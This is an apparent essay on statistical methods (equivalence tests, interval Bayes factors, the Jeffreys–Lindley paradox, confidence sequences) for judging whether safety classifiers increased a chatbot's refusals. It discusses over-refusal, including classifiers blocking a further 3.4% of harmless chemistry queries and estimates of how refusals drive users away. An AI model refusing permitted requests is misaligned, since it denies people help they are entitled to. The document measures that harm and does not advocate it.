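The mean is below 0.38 pp because the prior puts more weight on effects near zero. About 81% of the new distribution lies between −0.5 and 0.5 pp, so the odds that the effect is in this range have risen from 2.15 to 4.3, which gives a Bayes factor of about 2. The data are about twice as probable if the effect is small as if it is large.

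With the same prior, the point-null Bayes factor was 0.80, which slightly favoured an effect. The two results point in opposite directions because the data are a little hard to explain if the classifiers did nothing, but easy to explain if they raised refusals by 0.3 pp, which counts as a small effect. With a margin of only 0.06 pp, as the rule of thumb requires, the interval Bayes factor is also 0.80, so Berger and Delampady's approximation works well where they said it would.

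Choosing a prior is still a problem with an interval Bayes factor. The following table uses the same data and a margin of 0.5 pp throughout.

| Prior standard deviation | Probability inside, before the data | Probability inside, after the data | Interval Bayes factor | Point-null Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 pp | 90% | 92% | 1.3 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 pp | 68% | 81% | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 1 pp | 38% | 73% | 4.4 | 1.3 |
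| 5 pp | 8% | 70% | 27 | 5.7 |
| 10 pp | 4% | 70% | 55 | 11 |

A wide prior inflates the interval Bayes factor for the same reason it inflates the point-null one. Replacing the point with an interval makes the problem worse here, since a prior with a standard deviation of 10 pp gives a Bayes factor of 55 with the interval and 11 with the point.

The probability, given the data, that the effect lies inside the margin is much more stable than the interval Bayes factor. As the prior widens, this probability settles at about 70%, the same value a flat prior gives by treating every possible effect as equally likely. A flat prior can't produce an interval Bayes factor, because it spreads its probability over an unlimited range and leaves practically none inside the margin before the data are seen.

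The table's 55 and 70% describe the same analysis. The 70% is more useful to someone deciding whether to keep the classifiers, but readers also need the column before it. Someone who sees "92% probability of no relevant change" in the first row should know that the analyst had already put that probability at 90%.

### The region of practical equivalence

The other Bayesian method doesn't use Bayes factors. John Kruschke explains it in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* (2018). The analyst first chooses a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), the range of effects small enough to treat as zero in practice. For the classifiers, this could be −0.5 to 0.5 pp. The analyst then updates a prior with the data and finds the 95% highest density interval (HDI), the range that contains 95% of the posterior probability and in which every value is more credible than any value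 outside it.

If the whole HDI lies inside the ROPE, the analyst accepts zero for practical purposes. If it lies completely outside, the analyst rejects zero. Otherwise, the analyst makes no decision.

For the classifier example, a flat prior gives an HDI of −0.08 to 0.84 pp, the same as the ordinary 95% confidence interval. The normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 pp gives −0.10 to 0.73 pp. Both intervals extend beyond 0.5 pp, so the result is undecided, but they fit inside a ROPE of ±1 pp, so with that margin the analyst would accept zero for practical purposes.

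"Accepting zero" is an unfortunate phrase, because the analyst may be confident that the effect isn't zero. Suppose that the 19 extra refusals come from paired data. The HDI then runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 pp, which excludes zero but fits inside ±1 pp. Under Kruschke's rule, the analyst accepts zero, which means only that every credible value is close enough to zero. Shortening this to "we accepted the hypothesis of no effect" in a system card would mislead nearly every reader.

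Kruschke's rule resembles the two one-sided tests for equivalence, which pass if a 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin. In this example, the two methods would agree exactly with a flat prior and a 90% HDI, but Kruschke's rule usually uses a 95% HDI, which makes it stricter. With a baseline of 1.2%, a margin of 0.5 percentage points and identical refusal rates in the two groups, the equivalence test can pass with about 2,600 conversations per group, while Kruschke's rule needs about 3,600.

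Kruschke would prefer that researchers avoid all-or-nothing decisions where they can. In a textbook passage quoted in *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point (“Null”) Hypothesis*, he recommends reporting how much of the probability lies inside the ROPE for different widths when the case is close. With the 0.5 pp prior, the probability for the classifiers is 29% for a margin of 0.2 pp, 81% for 0.5 pp and 98% for 0.75 pp. Readers who disagree with the developer's margin can look up the probability for their own. Reporting the probabilities also distinguishes a study with an 81% probability inside the margin from one with 20%, which are both undecided under the decision rule.

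Berger and Delampady object that testing from intervals of this kind ignores what made zero special, since a value can lie outside a 95% interval without there being strong evidence against it. When the p-value is 0.05, zero sits right at the edge of the interval. Yet they calculate that the data then favour an effect over exactly zero by at most about 2.5 to 1, for any prior that is symmetric around zero and doesn't favour larger effects over smaller ones. This objection is serious when zero really is special, as it would be for the batch-invariant kernel, but it matters much less for a classifier, where zero is special only in being convenient.

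### Whether the choice of method matters

A developer who has chosen a single margin can use an equivalence test, an interval Bayes factor or a region of practical equivalence (ROPE). Maximilian Linde and colleagues compared the three in a simulation study, *Decisions about equivalence* (2023). They simulated experiments with 50 to 500 people in each group, true differences of up to half a standard deviation, and margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and counted how often each method declared the groups equivalent.

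According to *Preprint*, the team's summary on the Bayesian Spectacles blog, the equivalence test and the ROPE never declared equivalence when samples were relatively small. Both generally needed more than 250 people per group to be useful, even with the wider margins. The interval Bayes factor, with a threshold of 3 or 10, detected equivalence more often, but it also declared equivalence more often when the true difference was outside the margin. The team recommended that researchers rely more on Bayes factors, especially when they can't collect large samples.

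Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, thought this comparison was unfair because a method that declares equivalence more readily will also detect more true cases of it. They reran the simulation, with 25,000 datasets for each of 1,836 scenarios, but first adjusted the Bayesian methods so that all of them had the same maximum rate of false claims. The differences almost disappeared, except that the two one-sided tests remained weaker in small samples. For those samples, they recommend another frequentist test, which matched the Bayesian methods.

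Once the sample size, margin and prior are fixed, all the methods use the same two numbers, the observed difference and the spread of the data. They differ only in how small the difference must be to count as equivalence, so adjusting the threshold of one can make it match another.

The classifier example works the same way. With a margin of 0.5 pp and a standard error of 0.234 pp, the equivalence test passes if the observed difference is below about 0.115 pp. An interval Bayes factor has the same cutoff if its threshold is about 15 with the 0.5 pp prior, or about 200 with the 5 pp prior. The actual Bayes factors were 2 and 27, so both fail, as the equivalence test did. The wider prior seemed to provide strong evidence, but it has no advantage once the threshold is set to control the rate of false claims. Campbell and Gustafson also found that the width of the prior made no visible difference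 after calibration, although the thresholds needed for a 5% error rate ranged from 4 to 196.

Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2024) reply in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* that these results have little bearing on how researchers use the methods. Researchers use a conventional Bayes factor threshold, such as 3 or 10, rather than one calibrated to a 5% error rate, and the methods behave differently at those conventional thresholds.

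An interval Bayes factor can support equivalence when an equivalence test can't, but that support is often wrong in some settings. In the original simulations, the conventional thresholds produced false claims of equivalence more than 60% of the time in some scenarios with the narrowest margin. Suppose a developer has 1,000 conversations per group and observes a refusal rate of 1.2% in both. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 pp can't pass, but an interval Bayes factor with the 5 pp prior is about 27, well above the stricter threshold of 10. If the classifiers had raised refusals by 0.5 pp, a developer with this much data and this prior would still get a Bayes factor above 10 roughly half the time. With the 0.5 pp prior, equal refusal rates would give a Bayes factor of only 2.6, below even the looser threshold of 3.

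Linde and colleagues argue that if the true effect lies exactly on the margin, a test that declares equivalence about half the time is unbiased, since it favours neither answer. Simulations can't settle whether that balance is desirable. It makes sense for a researcher who considers both mistakes equally bad, but a reader of a system card has reason to want a stricter test, because the developer usually gains from a claim of no change and other people bear the harm if it is false.

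Campbell and Gustafson point out that Bayes factors offer another way to account for the harm from each kind of error. To minimise the average loss, a Bayesian should claim that the effect is small if the posterior odds of a small effect exceed the ratio of the loss from wrongly making that claim to the loss from wrongly withholding it. With the 0.5 pp prior, those odds are 4.3 to 1, so a developer should claim no relevant change if making the claim wrongly is less than 4.3 times as bad as withholding it wrongly. With a flat prior, the limit is 2.3 times. Some developers could reasonably accept those odds for a claim about refusals of harmless requests, but hardly anyone should accept them for a claim that misuse hadn't increased.

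The simulations are also limited because they count only declarations of equivalence, and so treat "undecided" and "there is a relevant change" as the same result. Göppert, Meyen and Franz, in *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*, set out to compare the three methods with undecided results allowed, which is closer to what a developer with 5,000 conversations and a 0.5 pp margin would face.

Campbell and Gustafson conclude that researchers may use whichever method they prefer if they can calibrate it and explain the results. Explaining the results is harder than it sounds. They cite magnitude-based inference, which became popular in sports medicine before anyone properly understood its error rates and led many researchers to false conclusions. Equivalence tests are probably the safest default for system cards, since their error rate doesn't depend on a prior and people in many fields already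 know how to read them. A developer who prefers a Bayesian method can get nearly the same protection by stating how often that method would yield "no relevant change" if the true change were exactly at the margin.

That statement would apply only to that sample size. A frequentist normally keeps the same error rate however many conversations there are, whereas a Bayesian who keeps the same prior and threshold accepts an error rate that changes with the sample size. Campbell and Gustafson say the only reliable way to tell the two apart is to see how they treat samples of different sizes.

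## How the verdicts change as the sample grows

Developers of popular chatbots can compare refusal rates over millions of conversations. That much data can worsen disagreements between statistical methods about whether an effect is exactly zero. In a large enough sample, the same counts can show a statistically significant change in refusals and also produce a Bayes factor that strongly favours no change. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

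The examples below assume a baseline refusal rate of 1%, separate samples of equal size, and a standard error calculated from a 1% rate in both groups.

### The same p-value in larger samples

Suppose five studies of different sizes each find a rise in refusals with a p-value of exactly 0.05. Each observed rise is then 1.96 standard errors. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so the larger studies observed smaller rises. The table gives the Bayes factor for an effect of exactly zero, using a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 pp.

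| Conversations in each group | Observed rise | p-value | BF01 | Probability of no effect, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.39 pp | 0.05 | 0.5 | 34% |
| 50,000 | 0.12 pp | 0.05 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 500,000 | 0.039 pp | 0.05 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 5 million | 0.012 pp | 0.05 | 12 | 92% |
| 50 million | 0.0039 pp | 0.05 | 37 | 97% |

The Bayes factor favours an effect by about 2 to 1 in the smallest of the five studies and no effect by 37 to 1 in the largest, although an analyst who tests for a difference would treat all five alike. It switches from favouring an effect to favouring no effect at about 33,000 conversations per group.

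The Bayes factor formula explains why. It multiplies √(1 + t²/s²), where t is the standard deviation of the prior and s is the standard error, by an exponential that depends mainly on z, the observed difference in standard errors. Once s is much smaller than t, the formula simplifies to

BF01 ≈ (t/s) × exp(−z²/2),

an approximation that Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, places at the centre of the paradox. The standard error is σ/√n, where σ is √[2p(1 − p)], or about 14 pp for a 1% refusal rate. Therefore

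BF01 ≈ √n × (t/σ) × exp(−z²/2).

If the p-value stays at 0.05 as the sample grows, the exponential stays at about 0.146. The prior and σ don't change either, so the Bayes factor grows in proportion to √n, and a hundred times as many conversations make it ten times as large.

The two hypotheses differ in how large a change they predict. At 50 million conversations per group, a rise of 0.0039 pp is still 1.96 standard errors from zero, so it is as surprising under the null as a rise of 0.39 pp was at 5,000. Under the alternative, changes of around half a percentage point were expected, and the probability of a true change no larger than 0.0039 pp in either direction was only about 0.6%. If the classifiers had an effect, it would be a strange coincidence for that effect to be so close to zero. Harold Jeffreys gave this explanation in the 1930s, and his advice was to "adopt the less remarkable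 coincidence".

### Jeffreys, Lindley and Bartlett

Jeffreys knew about the conflict from the start. According to Wagenmakers and Ly (2022, *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*), his first paper on these tests, in 1935, began by comparing two proportions, using what is now the independent-rates test with uniform priors. When the proportions were identical, the test favoured no difference by 3.6 to 1 with 40 observations in each sample and by 178 to 1 with 100,000 in each. The difference at which the Bayes factor equalled 1 grew from about 1.6 standard errors to about 3.2.

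A year later Jeffreys found a real case in astronomy. The node of Venus, the point where its orbit crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, seemed to be moving faster than Einstein's law of gravitation allowed. The excess was 3.5 standard errors (p = 0.0004), but with 12,319 observations, Jeffreys's Bayes factor favoured no excess by about 6 to 1. The astronomer Arthur Eddington also attributed the excess to chance because it was the largest of 15 such measurements. Jeffreys asked Ronald Fisher for his opinion. Fisher was inclined to trust Eddington on astronomy, but he pointed out that even after allowing for the 15 measurements, the probability was 0.006, ordinarily small enough to claim significance.

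In *Theory of Probability* (1939), Jeffreys called the growth with √n "a satisfactory feature". If a thorough search fails to find an effect, we should be more willing to believe that the effect is zero than if the search had been brief. He also thought his tests and Fisher's would very rarely lead to opposite decisions.

The paradox became famous after Lindley's *A Statistical Paradox* (1957) showed how extreme it could be. Lindley proved that for any nonzero prior probability of the null, there is a sample size at which a result can be significant at the 5% level while the null still has a 95% probability. An equivalent result holds for any other significance level. In his main example, the null had a prior probability of 50%. A just-significant result lowered that probability to 37% with 100 observations, left it at 50% with about 300, and raised it to 95% with about 100,000. Lindley concluded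 that a 5% significance level means different things in small and large samples.

Lindley's alternative hypothesis spread its probability evenly over an interval, but he forgot to include the interval's length in his formula. Maurice Bartlett corrected this within the year. He noticed that, with the same data, a longer interval raises the probability of the null, and an interval of unlimited length raises it to 100%, which he called a "silly answer".

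Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, argues that Jeffreys was wrong to expect few conflicts. With a prior as wide as the spread of single observations, a p-value of 0.05 and a 95% probability of the null occur together at a sample size of 16,816. Many datasets are now far larger than that. At a significance level of 1%, the equivalent conflict, with a 99% probability of the null, needs about 7.5 million observations. (Lovric's table gives 2.2 million, which doesn't fit the formula behind its other rows.)

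For refusals, a prior that wide would have a standard deviation of 14 pp, which is too wide for a finished classifier. The same conflict requires about 13 million conversations per group with the 0.5 pp prior, and about 133,000 with a 5 pp prior. Even with 5 million conversations per group and the 0.5 pp prior, p is below 0.05 while BF01 is above 1 only if the observed difference is between 1.96 and 2.96 standard errors. This happens about 5% of the time if there is no effect, and about 1% of the time if there is an effect whose size follows the prior. Lovric is right that ordinary large datasets can produce the paradox, but Jeffreys was right that most won't.

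### More data and wider priors

Lovric insists on separating the paradox, in which the sample grows while the prior stays the same, from what he calls Bartlett's anomaly, in which the prior widens while the data stay the same. He complains that the statistician Christian Robert confused the two in a 1993 paper and that others copied him.

Robert (2013) discusses both in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* and points out that they are mathematically equivalent. The Bayes factor depends on the prior and the standard error only through the ratio t/s, so making the prior ten times as wide has the same effect as making the standard error a tenth as large. A just-significant result from 5,000 conversations per group gives a BF01 of 3.7 with a 5 pp prior, the same as 500,000 conversations did with the 0.5 pp prior.

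The distinction still matters in practice, because a critic can reasonably object to a 5 percentage-point prior but would hardly object to a developer collecting more data. The anomaly can also occur without a large sample, since the 60 and 79 refusals favoured an effect under narrow priors and no effect under wide ones. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) derives an equation for the prior width at which this reversal happens.

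### When the observed effect stays the same

Bayes factors favour the null in very large samples only if the p-value stays fixed, which requires the observed effect to shrink as the sample grows. A real effect doesn't shrink in this way, so a classifier that truly adds one refusal in every 5,000 conversations will keep adding them at that rate however many conversations the developer samples.

The next table holds the observed rise at 0.02 pp. The equivalence test and the last column both use a 0.5 pp margin, and the last column also uses the 0.5 pp prior.

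| Conversations in each group | Refusals without and with the classifiers | p-value, difference | BF01, 0.5 pp prior | BF01, 5 pp prior | p-value, equivalence | Probability that the change is within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 and 51 | 0.92 | 2.7 | 25 | 0.008 | 99.3% |
| 500,000 | 5,000 and 5,100 | 0.31 | 15 | 152 | practically 0 | practically 100% |
| 5 million | 50,000 and 51,000 | 0.0015 | 0.5 | 5.1 | practically 0 | practically 100% |
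| 50 million | 500,000 and 510,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 100% |

At 50 million conversations per group, both tests of the hypothesis of exactly zero change reject it overwhelmingly. The observed rise is about ten standard errors, and the Bayes factor favours an effect by more than 10¹⁸ to 1 even with the wider prior. Robert emphasises this agreement, which he thinks most commentaries overlook. If there is a real effect, both the p-value and BF01 go to zero as the sample grows. If there is none, BF01 tends to grow, while the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A result that stays at exactly 1.96 standard errors as the sample grows would be unexpected under either hypothesis.

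Lindley's own paper includes an example. In a set of telepathy experiments, a Mrs Stewart guessed correctly 9,410 times in 37,100 trials, when chance alone would give about 7,420. Lindley calculated that the probability of no telepathy was of the order of 10⁻¹⁴⁰, so a large sample did nothing to protect the null here. (Researchers later found that Samuel Soal, who ran the experiments, had manipulated data in a related series. Neither kind of test can tell telepathy from fraud.)

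The Bayes factor eventually favours the right answer, but it can mislead at smaller sample sizes. With the 0.5 pp prior, BF01 rises from 2.7 to 15 before it falls, because it peaks when the observed rise is about one standard error. A developer who stopped at 500,000 conversations could report strong evidence, on Jeffreys's scale, that the classifiers had exactly no effect. At 5 million conversations, the same rise would favour an effect by 2 to 1. With the 5 pp prior, the Bayes factor still favours no effect by 5 to 1 at that sample size, although the p-value is 0.0015.

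None of these reversals should affect whether the developer keeps the classifiers. One extra refusal in 5,000 conversations burdens users equally in every row. The small-effect methods lead to the same conclusion at every sample size, that any change is within 0.5 pp. The equivalence test passes in every row. At 5,000 conversations, the interval Bayes factor with the 0.5 pp prior is already about 65, and Kruschke's rule accepts zero for practical purposes because the 95% highest density interval runs from −0.35 to 0.38 pp.

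With these methods, more data still make the estimate more precise. The 90% confidence interval is −0.31 to 0.35 pp at 5,000 conversations and 0.017 to 0.023 pp at 50 million. A developer with the larger sample can tell users almost exactly how many extra refusals to expect, provided the study has no errors that stay the same size as the sample grows.

### A true change equal to the margin

Small-effect methods don't converge on one answer if the true change exactly equals the margin, however much data the developer collects.

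If the classifiers truly raise refusals by 0.5 pp and the margin is also 0.5 pp, the observed rise in a large sample falls just below the margin about half the time and just above it the other half. As the sample grows, the observed rise gets closer to the margin, but the standard error shrinks at the same rate, so the calculated probability that the change is within the margin is still equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

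Each method then has a fixed chance of wrongly declaring that the change is too small to matter.

| Rule | Chance of claiming "no relevant change" in a large sample |
|---|---|
| Equivalence test at the 5% level | 5% |
| 95% highest density interval inside the margin | 2.5% |
| Interval Bayes factor above 10, with a 0.5 pp prior | 4% |
| Interval Bayes factor above 3, with a 0.5 pp prior | 13% |
| Interval Bayes factor above 10, with a 5 pp prior | 54% |
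| Interval Bayes factor above 3, with a 5 pp prior | 79% |

A wide prior remains a problem for the interval Bayes factor even with unlimited data. The 5 pp prior gives so little probability to changes inside the margin that the Bayes factor exceeds 10 once the data raise that probability to just 46%.

A true change is unlikely to equal the margin exactly, but one close to it takes a very large sample to classify. For an 80% chance of passing, an equivalence test needs about 490,000 conversations per group if the true rise is 0.45 pp, and about 12 million if it is 0.49 pp. Collecting that much data would rarely be worthwhile, because a developer who can accept a rise of 0.49 pp should also be able to accept 0.51 pp. It would be better to publish the interval and acknowledge that the change is about as large as the developer would accept.

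### Responses to the paradox

Many frequentists respond by lowering the significance level as the sample grows, which Egon Pearson called "quite legitimate" in 1953. Wagenmakers and Ly show that the paradox can also arise between two frequentists. One fixes the false alarm rate at 5% and then tries to miss as few real effects as possible. The other minimises a weighted total of false alarms and missed effects, and so becomes stricter as data accumulate, because a very large study can give up some power and still detect most real effects.

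To match a Bayes factor of 1 with the 0.5 pp prior, the significance level would have to be about 0.13 at 5,000 conversations per group, 0.011 at 500,000, 0.003 at 5 million and 0.0009 at 50 million. Little power is lost at the largest size, where the test would still detect a true rise of 0.01 pp about 96% of the time.

This removes most of the conflict, but it can make it easier for a developer to wrongly treat "not significant" as "no effect", since more results will fail to reach a stricter threshold. The philosopher and econometrician Aris Spanos also objects, in lecture notes, that only crude rules exist for lowering the threshold, because power depends on more than the sample size.

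Other statisticians blame the prior. Bartlett suggested narrowing it in proportion to 1/√n, since researchers who plan a large study presumably expect a small effect. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) reaches a related result by constructing a prior that expresses complete indifference to the sample size, which makes the Bayes factor independent of the sample size too.

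Wagenmakers and Ly reject Bartlett's suggestion because it makes strong support for the null impossible. Suppose the prior narrowed in proportion to the standard error, starting from a width of 0.5 pp at 5,000 conversations. BF01 could then never exceed 2.7, even if the two refusal rates were identical in 50 million conversations. People also collect large samples for reasons unrelated to the effect they expect, such as having the money or easy access to data. In a summary of their paper, Bayesian Spectacles adds that anyone who sees a tiny effect can say afterwards that the prior was too wide, and that data could never support the null if this were allowed.

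Their argument for keeping the prior fixed is convincing. A developer's expectations of a classifier should depend on the classifier, not on how many conversations the developer plans to examine. But the argument doesn't justify a prior that was too wide to begin with.

Spanos thinks the Bayesian side has the more serious problem. In his 2013 article *Who Should Be Afraid of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox?*, he argues that the mistake is to treat a significant result as equally good evidence for a particular effect at every sample size. He recommends using Deborah Mayo's severity, which here is the probability of seeing a smaller rise than the one observed if the true rise were only some stated value. With a p-value of 0.05, the claim that refusals rose by more than 0.05 pp has a severity of 0.96 at 5,000 conversations per group, 0.29 at 500,000 and almost zero at 50 million. The same p-value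 is therefore good evidence for a rise that large at 5,000 conversations per group and strong evidence against it at 50 million.

Spanos uses a particle-physics example from the statistician Mervyn Stone in *Revisiting the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2019). A theory predicts that exactly 20% of collisions will be type A, and physicists record 106,298 type A collisions in 527,135. The p-value is 0.0027, but with a uniform prior the Bayes factor favours the theory by about 8 to 1. Spanos points out that the same calculation favours the observed proportion, 20.165%, by about 722 to 1. He thinks it is a fallacy to present the 8 to 1 as evidence for 20% when nearby values fit far better.

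Jeffreys had already answered this kind of objection. The observed proportion always fits best, and a researcher who picks it after seeing the data should be penalized for having chosen it from so many possibilities. Averaging over the prior applies that penalty. But Spanos is right that readers may misunderstand the result. A Bayes factor of 8 for exactly 20% means that the data were eight times as probable under 20% as under a vague alternative, but it does not rule out 20.1%.

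Robert, writing partly in reply to Spanos, argues that the two methods measure different things. A p-value requires no alternative to the null, whereas a Bayes factor requires a stated one and uses only the data that occurred. He sees no reason why the two should agree numerically, even as the sample grows without limit. He also notes that severity depends on a judgment about what difference would be substantial, so a developer who uses it to claim that nothing important changed still has to choose a margin.

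How much the paradox matters depends on how seriously one takes an effect of exactly zero. Cousins says it arises when the null's width is much smaller than the standard error, which is much smaller than the width of the prior under the alternative. This is common in particle physics, where researchers may believe that a law holds far more precisely than they can measure. These conditions don't hold for a classifier with a margin of 0.5 pp, because that margin is already wider than the standard error at 5,000 conversations and about 80 times as wide at 5 million.

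Lovric thinks the only real solution is to replace the point null with an interval. Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, similarly sees the paradox as a conflict between statistical and practical significance. If p stays at 0.05 while the sample grows, the observed effect eventually falls well inside the margin. An equivalence test and an interval Bayes factor then both support a small effect.

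Wagenmakers and Ly replace the point null with a "peri-null", a narrow bell curve around zero, and find that the Bayes factor still comes to favour the null as the sample grows and the p-value stays fixed. They therefore disagree that the point null is the cause. The peri-null does limit how strongly the Bayes factor can favour the null. If the peri-null had a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points and the alternative had one of 0.5 percentage points, a just-significant result could never favour the null by more than 10 to 1.

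Both sides are right because they make different comparisons. Wagenmakers and Ly change only the Bayesian hypothesis and keep the ordinary p-value, so the conflict remains. Lovric also changes the frequentist test, and acknowledges that this is why the conflict disappears. Lovric's change is more useful to a developer because it makes both methods test whether the effect is small enough to accept.

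### Checking the results as traffic accumulates

Large samples of live traffic arrive gradually, and a developer can check the refusal rate every day. Repeated checks create another problem for ordinary p-values, because each one adds a chance of a false alarm.

In 1969, Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated how often repeated testing produces a false positive. If an intervention has no effect and an analyst tests at the 5% level after each equal batch of data, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14% with five checks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. With unlimited checks it rises to 100%. Lindley used this fact in 1957 to show that an experimenter who keeps collecting data until the result is significant will eventually succeed, even if there is no effect. Mayo (2025) lists this sort of flexibility among the reasons researchers so easily find impressive effects that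 aren't real.

An equivalence test gives a developer no reason to stop while the sample is small, but checking the results repeatedly still makes a false claim of equivalence more likely. If the true rise equals the margin and the developer stops as soon as the test passes, ten checks increase the chance of a false claim from 5% to about 17%.

An analyst who fixes the number of checks in advance can use a stricter significance level at each one. For ten equally spaced checks of a two-sided test, a level of about 0.0106 at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Medical trials often use such rules, but they are less convenient for a service that may monitor a safeguard indefinitely.

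Lindley thought that Bayesians could ignore the reason for stopping, because it doesn't change the likelihood of the data and so doesn't change the Bayes factor. His paradox also helps, because if there is no effect, an experimenter who waits for p to fall below 0.05 will often wait a long time, and a just-significant result in a large sample favours the null.

If the null is exactly true, the chance that the Bayes factor will ever favour an effect by 20 to 1 is at most 5%, however often a developer checks it. In that case, the Bayes factor behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. The gambler's average fortune never changes, so the chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20, as Jean Ville proved in 1939. For refusal rates, the 5% limit is approximate because the baseline rate is also unknown.

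The guarantee against claiming no change when there is one is much weaker. When there is an effect, the chance that BF01 ever exceeds 10 is at most 10% on average over the effects in the prior, but it can be far higher for a particular effect. With 5,000 conversations per group and a 5 pp prior, a true rise of 0.2 pp, which would mean a fifth more refusals, gives a BF01 above 10 about 63% of the time, even at a single check. This is compatible with the guarantee because such small effects are rare under the prior. A developer whose classifiers usually have small effects would make this mistake often.

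A confidence sequence, which Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced in 1967, avoids this dependence on the prior. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval at every sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true change. The guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval holds only at one sample size chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, the developer can check the results at any time, stop for any reason, and still rely on the latest interval.

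One common version comes from reversing the Bayes factor calculation. At each sample size, the analyst tests every possible value of the true change and keeps those that the data don't count against by 20 to 1 or more. With the normal approximation, the interval is

d ± s × √{ (1 + s²/t²) × [2 ln(20) + ln(1 + t²/s²)] }.

Here the analyst chooses t in advance to make the intervals narrow at the sample sizes that matter most, so t no longer represents a belief about the effect. The following intervals use a t of 0.5 pp.

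| Conversations in each group | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±0.39 pp | ±0.61 pp |
| 500,000 | ±0.039 pp | ±0.070 pp |
| 5 million | ±0.012 pp | ±0.024 pp |
| 50 million | ±0.0039 pp | ±0.0082 pp |

The developer can claim no relevant change as soon as the whole interval fits inside the margin, and the chance of ever making a false claim is at most 5%. But if the observed refusal rates are equal and the margin is 0.5 pp, the confidence sequence needs about 7,300 conversations per group, compared with about 3,000 for an ordinary 95% interval. For the 60 and 79 refusals in the classifier example, its interval would run from −0.34 to 1.10 pp, so the data would no longer rule out a rise of 1 pp. Sharma and colleagues describe a single sample of 5,000 conversations, though, and a developer who looks at the data only once doesn't need a confidence sequence.

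A poor choice of t widens the interval only slightly and does not affect the 95% guarantee. At 5,000 conversations, raising t from 0.5 pp to 5 pp widens the interval from ±0.61 to ±0.70 pp. The same change in the prior moved the Bayes factor for a just-significant result from 2 to 1 in favor of an effect to nearly 4 to 1 against one.

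## How the margin and the prior are chosen

Every method depends on someone's judgement of how large a change would matter or how large a change to expect. A developer can't determine how many extra refusals are acceptable by sampling more conversations. The table below uses the same 60 and 79 refusals throughout and varies only the judgement.

| Method | What someone has to choose | Result with one choice | Result with another |
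|---|---|---|---|
| Test of difference | Rise the study should detect | 1 pp: 97% power | 0.38 pp: 37% power |
| Equivalence test | Margin | 1 pp: no relevant change | 0.5 pp: not shown |
| Bayes factor for exactly zero | Standard deviation of the prior | 0.5 pp: slightly favours an effect | 5 pp: favours no effect by 5.7 to 1 |
| Probability that the change is within 0.5 pp | Standard deviation of the prior | 0.2 pp: 99% | 0.5 pp: 81% |

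The margin is the largest change someone could accept, while the prior describes the changes they expect. For example, a developer might expect a strict new classifier to raise refusals by 2 percentage points but accept a rise of at most 0.5 points. Evidence about past effects is therefore mainly useful for choosing the prior, and evidence about consequences for choosing the margin.

### What an extra refusal costs

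If a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, a rise of 0.38 pp means 380,000 more refusals every day, and a margin of 0.5 pp allows 500,000. Almost any margin looks reckless for a large service when it is expressed as a total. For one person, the 0.38 pp rise means one extra refusal in about 263 conversations, or one every seven or eight weeks for someone who starts five conversations a day.

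The extra refusals aren't spread evenly, though. The classifiers Sharma and colleagues tested blocked a further 3.4% of harmless chemistry-related queries. A chemistry student who asked five such questions a day would get an extra refusal about every six days. A test with one margin for all traffic could miss this, so a developer who cares about these users needs a second margin for them.

To quantify the loss from refusals, a developer has to know what users do after being refused. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated this from two public collections of chat logs. A simple comparison of refused and answered users is misleading, because people who send risky requests are less likely to continue whatever the model does. For the open model Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message, but only about 3 points less likely after adjustment for what they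 had asked.

Kireyev's method relies on randomness in how language models choose words, so the same prompt can be refused in one conversation and answered in another. In one matched pair, two users sent Vicuna-13b identical requests for a gangster's speech. The user who was refused left, and the other continued. Exact matches are rare, so the main estimate also uses two statistical models, both based on the prompt's text and a risk score. One predicts the chance of a refusal, and the other predicts the chance that the user continues. The estimate then compares refused conversations with similar ones that were answered.

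Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by between 2.9 percentage points (GPT-4o, in a sample of riskier conversations) and 17.4 points (the original GPT-4 of March 2023). The other six showed no distinguishable effect: Koala-13b, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, a Llama-13b model without chat training, and GPT-4o-mini in two different samples.

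As with refusal rates, "no distinguishable effect" can describe very different results. The 95% interval for GPT-4.1-mini runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.3, so any loss is small. For GPT-4o-mini in riskier conversations, the interval runs from a loss of 11.5 points to a gain of 1.8, so the loss could be larger than the 9.8 points that Kireyev found for a January 2024 version of GPT-4.

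If each refusal raises the chance that a conversation is cut short by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, 380,000 extra refusals would cut short about 11,000 to 66,000 conversations a day. A company willing to lose about 20,000 a day would set its margin at 0.11 pp using the highest estimate and 0.69 pp using the lowest. The observed rise of 0.38 pp lies between these margins, so even a company that knew exactly how many conversations it was willing to lose couldn't tell whether the classifiers were acceptable.

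Kireyev warns against applying these figures to other products, since the logs come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers. The loss per refusal also depends on who is using the model. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal in general traffic and 2.9 in the riskier sample. The estimates cover only prompts with some sign of risk, but a classifier can also block prompts with none.

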